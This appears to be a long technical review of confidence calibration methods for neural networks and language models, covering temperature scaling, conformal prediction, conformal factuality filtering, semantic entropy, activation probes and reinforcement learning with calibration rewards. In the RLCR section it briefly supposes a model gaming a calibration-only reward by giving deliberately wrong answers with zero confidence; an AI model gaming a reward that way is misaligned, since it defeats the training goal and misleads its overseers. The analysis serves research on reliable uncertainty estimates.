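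Temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence, though. Suppose a network gives one photograph probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 for two classes, and gives another 0.5 for one class and 0.1 for each of five others. The first answer has the higher confidence. Setting T = 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so the confidences become 0.60 and 0.83, and the second answer now ranks higher. This can affect which answers a user decides to check.

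Temperature scaling can't add information that the logits lack. If a clear photograph of a cat and a meaningless pattern both produce logits of 4, 2 and 1, both will get a confidence of 0.63 at T = 2. Any correction that uses only the logits has this limit, however many parameters it fits.

Fitting T can also fail if the network classifies every calibration example correctly, which can easily happen with a small calibration set. The log loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the best temperature would make every prediction certain. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T to be at least 1, so that the correction can never raise confidence. This is safe for an overconfident network, but it would prevent the increase in confidence that many newer networks need.

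### Newer networks and shifted data

By 2021 the pattern in Guo and colleagues' results no longer held in general. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found no overall tendency for recent or more accurate image models to be worse calibrated, and vision transformers were among the best calibrated. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) quotes the study's further finding that the newest architectures remained better calibrated than older ones even after temperature scaling.

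Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three later designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were instead underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt got 86.2% of the images right with an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer got 81.8% right with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the older network, leaving ConvNeXt the better calibrated of the two. The study did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence, which could be the architecture, the large amount of pretraining data, or the training techniques.

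The correction was less reliable when the test images differed from the calibration images. Hekler and colleagues fitted it on clean photographs and tested it on corrupted ones, at five levels of severity. At the two highest levels, temperature scaling increased EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. Corruption usually lowers accuracy more than confidence. EVA's initial underconfidence partly offset this effect, until temperature scaling raised its confidence to match its accuracy on clean images. An older ResNet and the vision transformer still benefited from correction on two sets of shifted photographs, though less on the harder set.

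A milder shift can cause the same problem. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) tested brain tumour scan classifiers trained with label smoothing, which discourages extreme probabilities. The fitted temperatures were all between 0.58 and 0.68. The networks were 98–99% accurate on the scans used to fit T, but the test scans were harder. Judged by the ECE alone, temperature scaling was a clear success, lowering it in eight of nine runs, but the Brier and log scores on the test set stayed the same or got slightly worse.

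### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

For a yes-or-no question with a single logit z, Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b:

probability of yes = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b)))

Temperature scaling is the case where a = 1/T and b = 0. A nonzero b moves every prediction towards yes or no, which helps if the network predicts yes too often.

Isotonic regression fits a step function to the outcomes without assuming a formula. It minimizes squared error, subject to the rule that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Suppose six calibration examples, sorted from the lowest score to the highest, have the answers no, no, yes, no, yes, yes. The third and fourth are in the wrong order, so the method averages them. The fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, which means four examples get complete certainty from a fit to only six.

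Isotonic regression needs more labelled data than Platt scaling because each step in its curve averages the labels of only the examples on that step. A step at 0.8 with 25 examples has a standard error of 0.08. Reducing that to 0.008 takes 2,500 examples, and a curve with ten such steps would need 25,000. Platt scaling uses every example to estimate the same two numbers, so a few hundred may be enough. But if its S-shaped curve is wrong for a particular network, more data won't fix it, whereas isotonic regression can learn almost any rising curve.

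The published comparisons mostly fit this account. Guo and colleagues had 5,000 calibration images for CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013, while isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.050. Isotonic regression required a separate function for each of the 100 classes, with about 50 images of each. Matrix scaling, a generalisation of Platt scaling that lets every logit affect every class, has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes, and it raised the ECE to 0.255.

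Hekler and colleagues also used about 5,000 calibration images for ImageNet, but with a version of isotonic regression that preserves the network's choice of class. This method beat temperature scaling on every network. On four sets of medical images, however, temperature scaling was more reliable. The smallest of these sets has only 780 images, but the largest has 109,309, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the result.

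### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a corrected probability, and the set contains the right label with a chosen probability. In the usual version, split conformal prediction, the user chooses an error rate α and then follows these steps:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that the network did not train on.
2. Give each one a score that is high when the network did badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability of the correct label.
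3. Sort the scores and take the one in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and return all the labels whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration scores and a target of 90%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. For an input with probabilities of 0.63 for cat, 0.23 for dog and 0.14 for fox, the set contains cat and dog.

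The "+ 1" accounts for the new example, which isn't in the calibration set. This correction matters most when n is small. With eight calibration examples, k is 8.1 rounded up to 9, but there are only eight scores, so the only safe answer is the set of all labels.

The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from the same source satisfy it. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the standard argument, which for 99 scores without ties goes as follows:

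- Add the score of the new input's correct label to the 99 calibration scores. By exchangeability, its rank among the 100 is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100.
- The set contains the correct label exactly when that score is no higher than the 90th calibration score, which means that its rank is 90 or lower.
- The probability of this is 90/100.

In general the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

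The argument doesn't depend on how good the network is, so the guarantee holds even for a very bad one, but a bad network produces larger sets. If its probabilities were random, it would have to return about 90% of the labels to reach 90% coverage.

### What the coverage guarantee leaves out

The 90% coverage is an average over inputs. Suppose 80% of a hospital's scans are easy, and their sets always contain the right diagnosis. The other 20% are difficult, and their sets contain it only half the time. The overall coverage is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, as required, but a patient with a difficult scan has only a 50% chance that the set includes the right diagnosis.

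The coverage guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) emphasizes that coverage varies between calibration sets but is fixed for any given set. If the threshold is the kth smallest of n calibration scores and the draws are independent, coverage follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) states. With 99 scores and a 90% target, this is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.03. About 6% of calibration sets would give coverage below 85%. With 999 scores, the standard deviation falls below 0.01.

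Exchangeability fails under distribution shift. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the correct label's score exceeds the old threshold on 30% of scans, coverage drops to 70%, and the procedure does not detect the change. The hospital would have to collect labelled scans from the new machine and recalculate the threshold.

### Sampling until one answer is probably right

An image classifier can score every label, but a language model has too many possible answers to list. In *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023), Quach, Fisch and colleagues instead build the set by sampling. Their program draws answers one at a time and discards any to which the model assigns too low a probability or that nearly repeat an earlier one. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set passes a threshold, or after 20 samples.

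If each sample were independently right 40% of the time, the chance that k samples were all wrong would be 0.6^k, which falls below 10% at five samples. Real samples tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the researchers choose their thresholds by testing them on calibration prompts. Suppose the set may lack an acceptable answer on at most 10% of prompts, and there are 100 calibration prompts. A system with a true failure rate of 10% would fail on four or fewer of them only 2.4% of the time, so thresholds that produce at most four failures pass a test at the 5% level. Trying many combinations of thresholds requires a stricter test. The resulting guarantee is stronger than the usual conformal one because the failure rate stays below the limit for at least 95% of calibration sets.

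Quach and colleagues tried this on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. The average failure rate never exceeded the chosen limit. On the trivia questions, sets scored by the model's own probabilities were less than half as large as sets made by drawing a fixed number of samples.

If the model rarely finds a right answer in 20 attempts, no threshold can meet a strict target and the method returns nothing. An answer counts as "acceptable" if it passes an automatic check. For the news summaries, the check was sufficient overlap in wording with a summary written by a person, so a summary containing a false statement could pass. The reader also still has to work out which member of the set is the good one.

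### Deleting claims until the rest is probably true

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that returns a single answer and makes it less specific. GPT-4 writes an answer, splits it into separate claims, and gives each one a confidence score. The best of the paper's scoring methods samples five more answers to the same question and counts how many contain the claim. The program then deletes every claim that scores below a threshold and merges the rest into a new text.

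To set the threshold, people label the claims in a set of calibration answers as true or false. Each answer's conformal score is the lowest threshold that would remove all of its false claims. If an answer has claims with confidence scores of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and only the claim with a 3 is false, its conformal score is just above 3. The program then takes the corrected quantile of the conformal scores, as before. If the target is 80%, the same proof shows that at least 80% of new answers will contain no false claims.

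The amount of text lost depends on how the false claims rank by confidence. If an answer has ten claims and the only false one has the lowest confidence, deleting that claim is enough. If the false claim has the third-highest confidence, eight claims must be deleted, including seven true ones.

| Questions | Answers with no false claims, before | After | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
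| Google search questions | about 75% | about 90% | about a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | about 75% | about 90% | about a tenth |

From a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter deleted his date of birth and some award nominations but kept his newspaper career, so the answer was still useful. The guarantee alone doesn't ensure this, because an empty answer also counts as correct, even though it is in effect a refusal.

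These figures are rough because they come from 50 questions of each kind. GPT-4 answered all of them, so the figures don't show how much text a current model would lose. Each trial of the guarantee used half of the questions for calibration, and the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 0.09 across trials. A system set up this way with a target of 80% could easily get only 70% of its answers fully correct. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) points out that a stronger model, retrieved documents or a better confidence score would let more claims stay.

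Recent work has concentrated on two weaknesses of deletion, one of which is that the average can hide differences between topics, for example between famous and obscure people. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a 2024 extension by Cherian and colleagues that provides guarantees for subgroups of prompts. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) varies the threshold with the prompt when the user receives a set of answers.

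The other weakness is that the filter judges each claim separately, although claims often depend on each other. Deleting the second step of a mathematical argument leaves the third without support. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a method that records which claims follow from which and keeps only sets of claims that still make sense together. The method assumes that someone knows the true dependencies, which is often unrealistic.

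*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) samples from the model's distribution over answers, restricted to those whose claims score above a threshold, instead of deleting parts of finished text. This met the target for factuality and produced more useful answers than deletion did, especially when the claims were closely connected. The method works less well when the model gives almost no probability to such answers, because there is little to sample from and the threshold is hard to estimate.

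All these guarantees depend on how claims are judged to be true. Mohri and Hashimoto checked the claims themselves, after finding many errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which filters answers that draw on several documents, uses an automatic verifier, so its targets of 90% and 95% refer to claims that the verifier would accept. The paper used only 60 questions. If half were used for calibration, the threshold for 95% would be the highest of 30 scores, and a single unusual answer could determine how much text the filter removes from every later answer.

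## Getting confidence from a language model's answers and internal states

The corrections in the previous section all start from a confidence score. A language model gives a probability for every token, but the user wants to know whether the whole answer is right. Researchers have tried to get a better score from the model's repeated answers, its statements about its own confidence, and its hidden activations. They have also trained models to report such a score.

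### The probability of the exact wording

The probability of the whole token sequence is the score that takes the least compute, because the model already computes the token probabilities as it writes and needs no extra forward pass. But this score covers only one exact wording, so it can be low even if the model almost always gives the same answer in different words, as with the three ways of answering "Paris".

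Length adds to the problem. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a one-token answer scores 0.9 and a 20-token sentence scores 0.9²⁰ = 0.12. The usual repair is length normalisation, which averages the log probabilities of the T tokens instead of adding them:

score = exp[(1/T) Σ ln p(token)]

Both answers then score 0.9. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, say that length normalisation has had some practical success but little theoretical justification. It can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a 20-token sentence gives the date of a treaty, and the date is a single token with a probability of 0.2, while the other 19 tokens each have 0.99. The normalised score is still 0.91.

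When a model reasons before answering, the probability it gives its answer is usually too high. The reasoning has typically settled on an answer by the time the model writes it out, so the final tokens get probabilities near 1 even if the reasoning was poor. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested a model with 7 billion weights and found that the average probability of its answer tokens had an ECE of 0.36 on the kind of question it had trained on.

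The same score was the best in the comparison at ranking those answers. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.72, meaning a random right answer had a higher score than a random wrong one 72% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. A score like this carries useful information but is on the wrong scale, and a correction fitted after training might fix much of the scale error. On other subjects, the score's AUROC fell to 0.60.

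### Asking whether the answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues asked the model a second question about its answer. In their P(True) method, as Farquhar and colleagues describe it, the model first samples several answers. It then receives a new prompt containing those answers, the most probable one repeated, and the question of whether that one is (a) true or (b) false. The confidence is the probability that the next token is "a". This avoids the problem of phrasing, because the reply is a single letter.

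The check takes one pass through the new prompt, but sampling the alternatives takes much more computation. Farquhar and colleagues also put up to 20 solved examples in the prompt, so their version needed some labelled data. Their version's average AUROC was 0.698, hardly better than the 0.691 for the entropy of the token sequences. The method seemed to improve with model size, so it may work better on today's larger models.

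The main weakness is that the same model gives the answer and checks it. If its training data contained a common misconception, the model may repeat it and then give "true" a high probability.

### Agreement among samples

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter for false claims already did this by counting how many of five new answers contained a claim. Farquhar and colleagues turned agreement into a single number called semantic entropy:

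1. Sample ten answers from the model with different random seeds.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other, given the question. A second language model judges this.
3. Estimate the probability pₖ of each group by adding up the probabilities of its answers. If token probabilities are unavailable, use the group's share of the ten samples.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups, H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

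Suppose someone asks which mutant protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Six of the ten answers say KRAS G12C, which is right, three say KRAS G12D, and one says KRAS G12V. Using the shares,

H = 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.898 nats.

This doesn't change if all six correct answers use different words. An entropy computed over exact wordings would treat them as six different answers.

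| How ten samples split | Share of the largest group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.325 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.898 |
| Ten different answers | 0.1 | 2.303 |

Semantic entropy needs a further correction before anyone can read it as a confidence, because it isn't a probability of being right. It also describes the question rather than a particular answer, so it is still 0.898 if the user sees the lone G12V answer. The share of the largest group is easier to interpret, and the two measures can disagree. An even split between two answers has a lower entropy than the 6–3–1 split, although its largest group has a smaller share.

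Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and task, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The tasks covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, real search queries and arithmetic word problems. Semantic entropy's average AUROC was 0.790, about 0.09 higher than P(True)'s.

The method requires generating ten more answers per question. The same weights produce all ten, so the answers can share the prompt's cache, but the differences between them don't reflect uncertainty about the weights. To group the answers, the program compares each new one with one member of every existing group. Each comparison takes two judgements, one in each direction, so ten entirely different answers require 45 comparisons and 90 judgements.

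Long answers need more steps, because two biographies of the same person can differ just by covering different parts of their life. The researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and checked whether these agreed with the claim. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

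The grouping step can go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave the exact date in October 1998 and others gave only the year. The program put the two kinds in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. In the sotorasib example, splitting the six matching answers into two groups of three would raise the entropy from 0.898 to 1.314.

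*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) argues that this fragility is common, because an extra correct detail or an uninformative word can change the judgement. Its method uses a sentence encoder, which turns text into a list of numbers, to measure how similar each answer is to every other, instead of sorting the answers into groups. Ideally the similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 for the rest. For the sotorasib answers, the eigenvalues of the resulting 10 × 10 table, which summarise its structure, would then be 6, 3, 1 and seven zeros. Small errors by the encoder shift these eigenvalues a little, whereas a small error in sorting could split a group in two.

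A small classifier then learns to estimate the probability that an answer is right from the eigenvalues. Hoche and colleagues report the best average AUROC and ECE across six models and eight data sets, and say the method remains effective with only 200 labelled examples. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it also works with models available only through a company's interface.

Semantic entropy can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning another random seed might have produced a different one. Their tests counted every kind of mistake, so the AUROC of 0.790 suggests that many of the tested models' errors were confabulations. The proportion may differ in newer models.

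*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming, using models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. The two best methods overall measured agreement by scoring the similarity of pairs of samples. The ranking of methods changed with the task and with whether the model reasoned before answering. Larger models also had lower uncertainty by every method tested on models with accessible internals, which is good only if they are also right more often.

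### Confidence stated in words

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as "80%", along with its answer. This needs only a few extra tokens and no access to the model's internals. But the model generates the number like any other text, and nothing in ordinary training ties it to how often the model is right.

In small models without special training, stated confidence is nearly useless. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, asked ten open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) how likely they were to answer each multiple-choice question correctly. Stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with the probability that the model gave to the right option. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B without special training got 39.7% of its answers right on questions that require combining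 several facts, with an ECE of 0.53. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 93%. The AUROC was 0.54, so its stated confidence also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

This is a base model, and Nakkiran and colleagues found base models to be well calibrated when they measured confidence by the share of samples with the same meaning. A model can therefore produce different answers in about the right proportions and still state a badly wrong confidence when asked for a number. Its knowledge uncertainty and the words it uses to describe that uncertainty come from different parts of what it learned, and its training text contains few correct reports of its own error rate.

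Larger models and models trained on human feedback may do better. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that such models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. But they also cite a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues that found stated confidence too high. Mei and colleagues found in 2025 that longer reasoning can make models more overconfident, but that asking them to examine their own reasoning can improve calibration.

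### Reading the hidden activations

As a language model processes text, every layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called its hidden activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists, h, and predicts something about the answer. The usual version is a logistic regression,

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v·h + b)))

where training sets the list of weights v and the number b. The language model itself stays unchanged. Since it has to compute h anyway, the probe adds one multiplication per number in the list, which is negligible next to a forward pass.

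An accuracy probe learns to predict whether an answer is right, so training it requires questions with known correct answers. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to predict semantic entropy instead, which doesn't require correct answers. For each training question, they saved the activations from one answer, sampled ten more answers, computed the semantic entropy, and labelled it high or low. Once trained, the probe estimates semantic entropy from a single answer, with no further sampling.

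These probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and task. They did only slightly worse when applied to the last token of the question. A program could therefore identify a question the model is likely to be uncertain about after one forward pass and send it elsewhere without generating an answer.

The two kinds of probe detected wrong answers about equally well on the tasks they had trained on. On new tasks, the semantic entropy probes had a higher AUROC, by 0.02 to 0.11 on average, depending on the model and answer length. They still did worse than sampling ten answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that an accuracy probe may learn which subjects the model is bad at, and that this helps little when the subjects change.

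Damani and colleagues' accuracy probe transferred poorly, with an ECE of 0.10 on the kind of question it was trained on and 0.38 on six other data sets. Its AUROC was close to guessing on both, at 0.55 and 0.53, so even the low ECE came mostly from average confidence matching overall accuracy. Hoche and colleagues point out that probes also depend on one language model's internal representations, so someone has to retrain or adapt them whenever the model changes.

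A successful probe shows that a simple formula can predict the target from the activations, but the prediction may depend only on the type of question. For example, one of Kossen and colleagues' data sets, on biology, includes many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low semantic entropy because few different answers are possible. A probe could score well on that data set just by recognising such questions.

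To test for such shortcuts, they gave Llama 2 7B the same trivia questions with and without a passage containing the answer. The passage raised accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered the average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy also fell, although the probe had not been trained on questions with passages. Since the questions were the same, the probe must have responded to more than their subject or form. It could still have responded just to the presence of a passage, and a test with misleading passages would have helped to check this.

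Even if the activations contain a measure of uncertainty, the model may not use it. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied models that recommend flights after seeing which flights a user chose in earlier rounds. Qiu and colleagues had trained one of these models on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and another on the users' actual choices. Probes of the middle layers recovered a distribution over the user's preferences from both models, and the distribution was closer to the correct posterior in the model trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations.

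But a closer match did not predict better recommendations on individual cases. The second model's activations also contained more information about the user's preferences than its recommendations reflected. The task is narrow, but the results suggest more generally that a probe can find a sensible estimate of uncertainty in a model even when the model's answers and stated confidence do not reflect it.

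### Why ordinary reinforcement learning makes answers too certain

Reinforcement learning (RL) scores a model's answers and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For reasoning models, the score is usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This score doesn't reward a model for keeping its probabilities calibrated.

Suppose that for some type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A calibrated model that samples A and B in those proportions is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model that always answers A is right 60% of the time, so the training pushes the model towards always answering A. If the model learned to do that, ten samples would all agree on an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

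This may help to explain why Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models' calibration disappeared after further training. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is an early source for the same loss, and Damani and colleagues cite it when they say that standard RL often erodes calibration. It also suggests that semantic entropy may become less informative as models undergo more RL. But semantic entropy did well on Llama 2 models that had already been trained for chat, so the effect is not total.

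### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), makes the model state a confidence q with every answer and subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
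| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is q = p, because the Brier score is proper. The expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer that is most likely to be right.

Both terms are necessary. With the penalty alone, the expected reward would be −p(1 − p), which is zero at both p = 1 and p = 0. A model could then get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues see this risk in earlier methods that rewarded only calibration.

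Replacing the Brier penalty with the log score would bring the problem back. An answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.19, while a deliberate mistake with zero confidence would score 0. The Brier penalty avoids this because it cannot exceed 1, the reward for a right answer.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a numerical confidence. The table shows the results on HotpotQA and the averages over six other data sets, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

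| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other data sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary RL and a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Isha Puri, one of the paper's two lead authors, says in MIT News' *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* (2026) that ordinary RL hurts calibration. The table supports this only for data sets the model wasn't trained on. After training on HotpotQA, the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on the other data sets. After training on mathematics, it fell from 0.39 to 0.26 on mathematics but rose from 0.45 to 0.49 on other subjects.

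On HotpotQA, the ECE fell after ordinary RL because accuracy rose closer to the stated confidence, which was still far too high. The model was wrong on 37% of the questions and had an ECE of 0.37, which is what one would see if it claimed to be certain of every answer. The AUROC of 0.50 fits this explanation. The lower ECE therefore doesn't mean that the stated confidence became more informative. On the other data sets, accuracy hardly changed, so it didn't offset the higher confidence.

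On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The drop in ECE matches the reduction of up to 90% that MIT News reports. On unfamiliar data sets, ECE fell by about half, from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still high enough to mislead anyone who takes the model's stated confidence literally.

The separate classifier in the table is a second model with 7 billion weights, trained to judge the first one's answers. Its ECE was not much worse than RLCR's, but it took far more memory and computation and was worse at ranking answers on unfamiliar subjects. After training on mathematics, both methods had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics problems, but the classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 and RLCR had 0.67. A short warm-up on 500 written analyses of uncertainty raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78, but lowered its accuracy on other subjects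 from 50.9% to 43.8%.

RLCR still needs only one pass through the model per token, but its responses are longer, averaging 249 tokens on HotpotQA compared with 92 after ordinary RL. Most of the extra tokens were the analysis of uncertainty. Telling the RLCR model to leave this out shortened its responses to 113 tokens and raised its ECE only to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained with ordinary RL reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. So most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, and users can keep much of it with short responses.

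Damani and colleagues also checked whether the confidences were consistent. If a question has only one right answer, the average confidences a model states for different answers should add up to at most 1. On HotpotQA, RLCR's sums were close to 1. On other data sets they were often higher, so the model still gave too much total confidence to contradictory answers, although less than after ordinary RL.

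### What a model learns when it trains to predict its own accuracy

A model with well-calibrated confidence might have learned to detect its mistakes, or it might have learned that answers it gives consistently are usually right. To distinguish these possibilities, Yax and colleagues trained ten small models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option. Each model had a low-rank adapter and a probe that turned its last activations into a number from 0 to 1. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers held out some categories of each for testing.

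They compared the predictions with two quantities. One was the model's accuracy on a question, meaning the probability that it gave to the correct option. The other was its consistency,

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where H is the entropy of its probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 1 if all the probability is on one option and 0 if it is spread evenly.

| Probabilities for options A, B, C and D | Correct option | Accuracy | Consistency |
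|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | A | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | B | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | A | 0.25 | 0 |

A model that has learned to detect its mistakes should predict low accuracy in the second row, while a model that relies on consistency will predict high accuracy.

Training raised the average correlation between predicted and actual accuracy from 0.04, for confidence stated in words, to 0.73, for the probe, so some of the gain may come from the change of format. In arithmetic, the predictions matched accuracy more closely than consistency. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlations were 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. In medicine, the model's predictions matched consistency (0.94) more closely than accuracy (0.81), and they were high for many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option.

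The difference seems to depend on how close the test questions are to the training questions. In arithmetic, the models had trained on medium and hard multiplication, and the held-out category was easy multiplication. In medicine, the held-out categories were whole subjects, such as ophthalmology. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions again followed consistency more closely. Across about 38,600 test questions, the predictions followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less like the training data.

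The predictions still have some use in unfamiliar subjects. A correlation of 0.81 with accuracy is high, and consistency is a good guide wherever a model is usually right. But consistency is least helpful for errors the model makes every time, which are the ones users most need to catch. Yax and colleagues argue that such errors may be undetectable from the model's internal signals, because a firmly learned false belief can produce the same signal as a true one. They think the models that did predict accuracy had learned which kinds of question they tend to get wrong, as an outside observer could.

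Kossen and colleagues' results fit this account, since their probes for semantic entropy transferred to new tasks better than their probes for accuracy. The rise in RLCR's calibration error on unfamiliar data sets fits it too, although those models reasoned before answering and Yax and colleagues' models did not. Yax and colleagues' experiment used only small models with weights rounded to 4 bits, and only multiple-choice questions. Larger models that can check an answer by calculating or looking for contradictions might detect more of their consistent mistakes.

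The model also cannot answer questions while the trained adapter is on, so a program has to process each question twice, with the adapter on for the prediction and off for the answer. This still takes far less computation than sampling ten answers. However, the predictions will follow accuracy only if someone collects questions with known answers from the subject where people will use the model.

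## Testing whether the confidence can be trusted

A confidence score can be reliable on one set of questions and misleading on the next, as it was for the models that learned to predict their own accuracy. Anyone who wants to rely on such a score has to test it on questions like the ones the model will meet in use:

1. Hold out labelled examples that played no part in training the network, fitting a correction or choosing a threshold.
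2. Sort the answers by confidence, divide them into groups of equal size, and plot each group's accuracy against its average confidence. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence and points above it show underconfidence.
3. Compute a proper score, such as the Brier score, and compare it with the score for always stating the overall accuracy.
4. Measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, usually with the AUROC.
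5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on data that differ from the training data in ways the model is likely to meet.
6. Repeat them on subgroups, such as subjects, languages or types of patient.

A single measure is not enough, because each one can look good when the confidence is bad.

### How each measure can mislead

The ECE depends on the choice of bins, and *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) says the 2015 paper that introduced the ECE left that choice ambiguous. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network answers 1,000 questions, always with a confidence close to 0.8. With 10 bins of 100 answers, chance alone moves a bin's accuracy about 0.03 away from its confidence on average, so the measured ECE is about 0.03 instead of zero. With 100 bins of 10 answers, the measured ECE is about 0.10.

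This error also depends on accuracy. If the same network's confidence and accuracy were both 0.98, its ECE with 10 bins would be only about 0.01. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* warns that the choice of ECE variant can therefore change which model looks best calibrated. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models and that bins with equal numbers of answers give more accurate estimates. A simple way to estimate how large an ECE chance alone would produce is to simulate a right-or-wrong outcome for every answer, using its stated confidence as the probability that it is right, and recompute the ECE.

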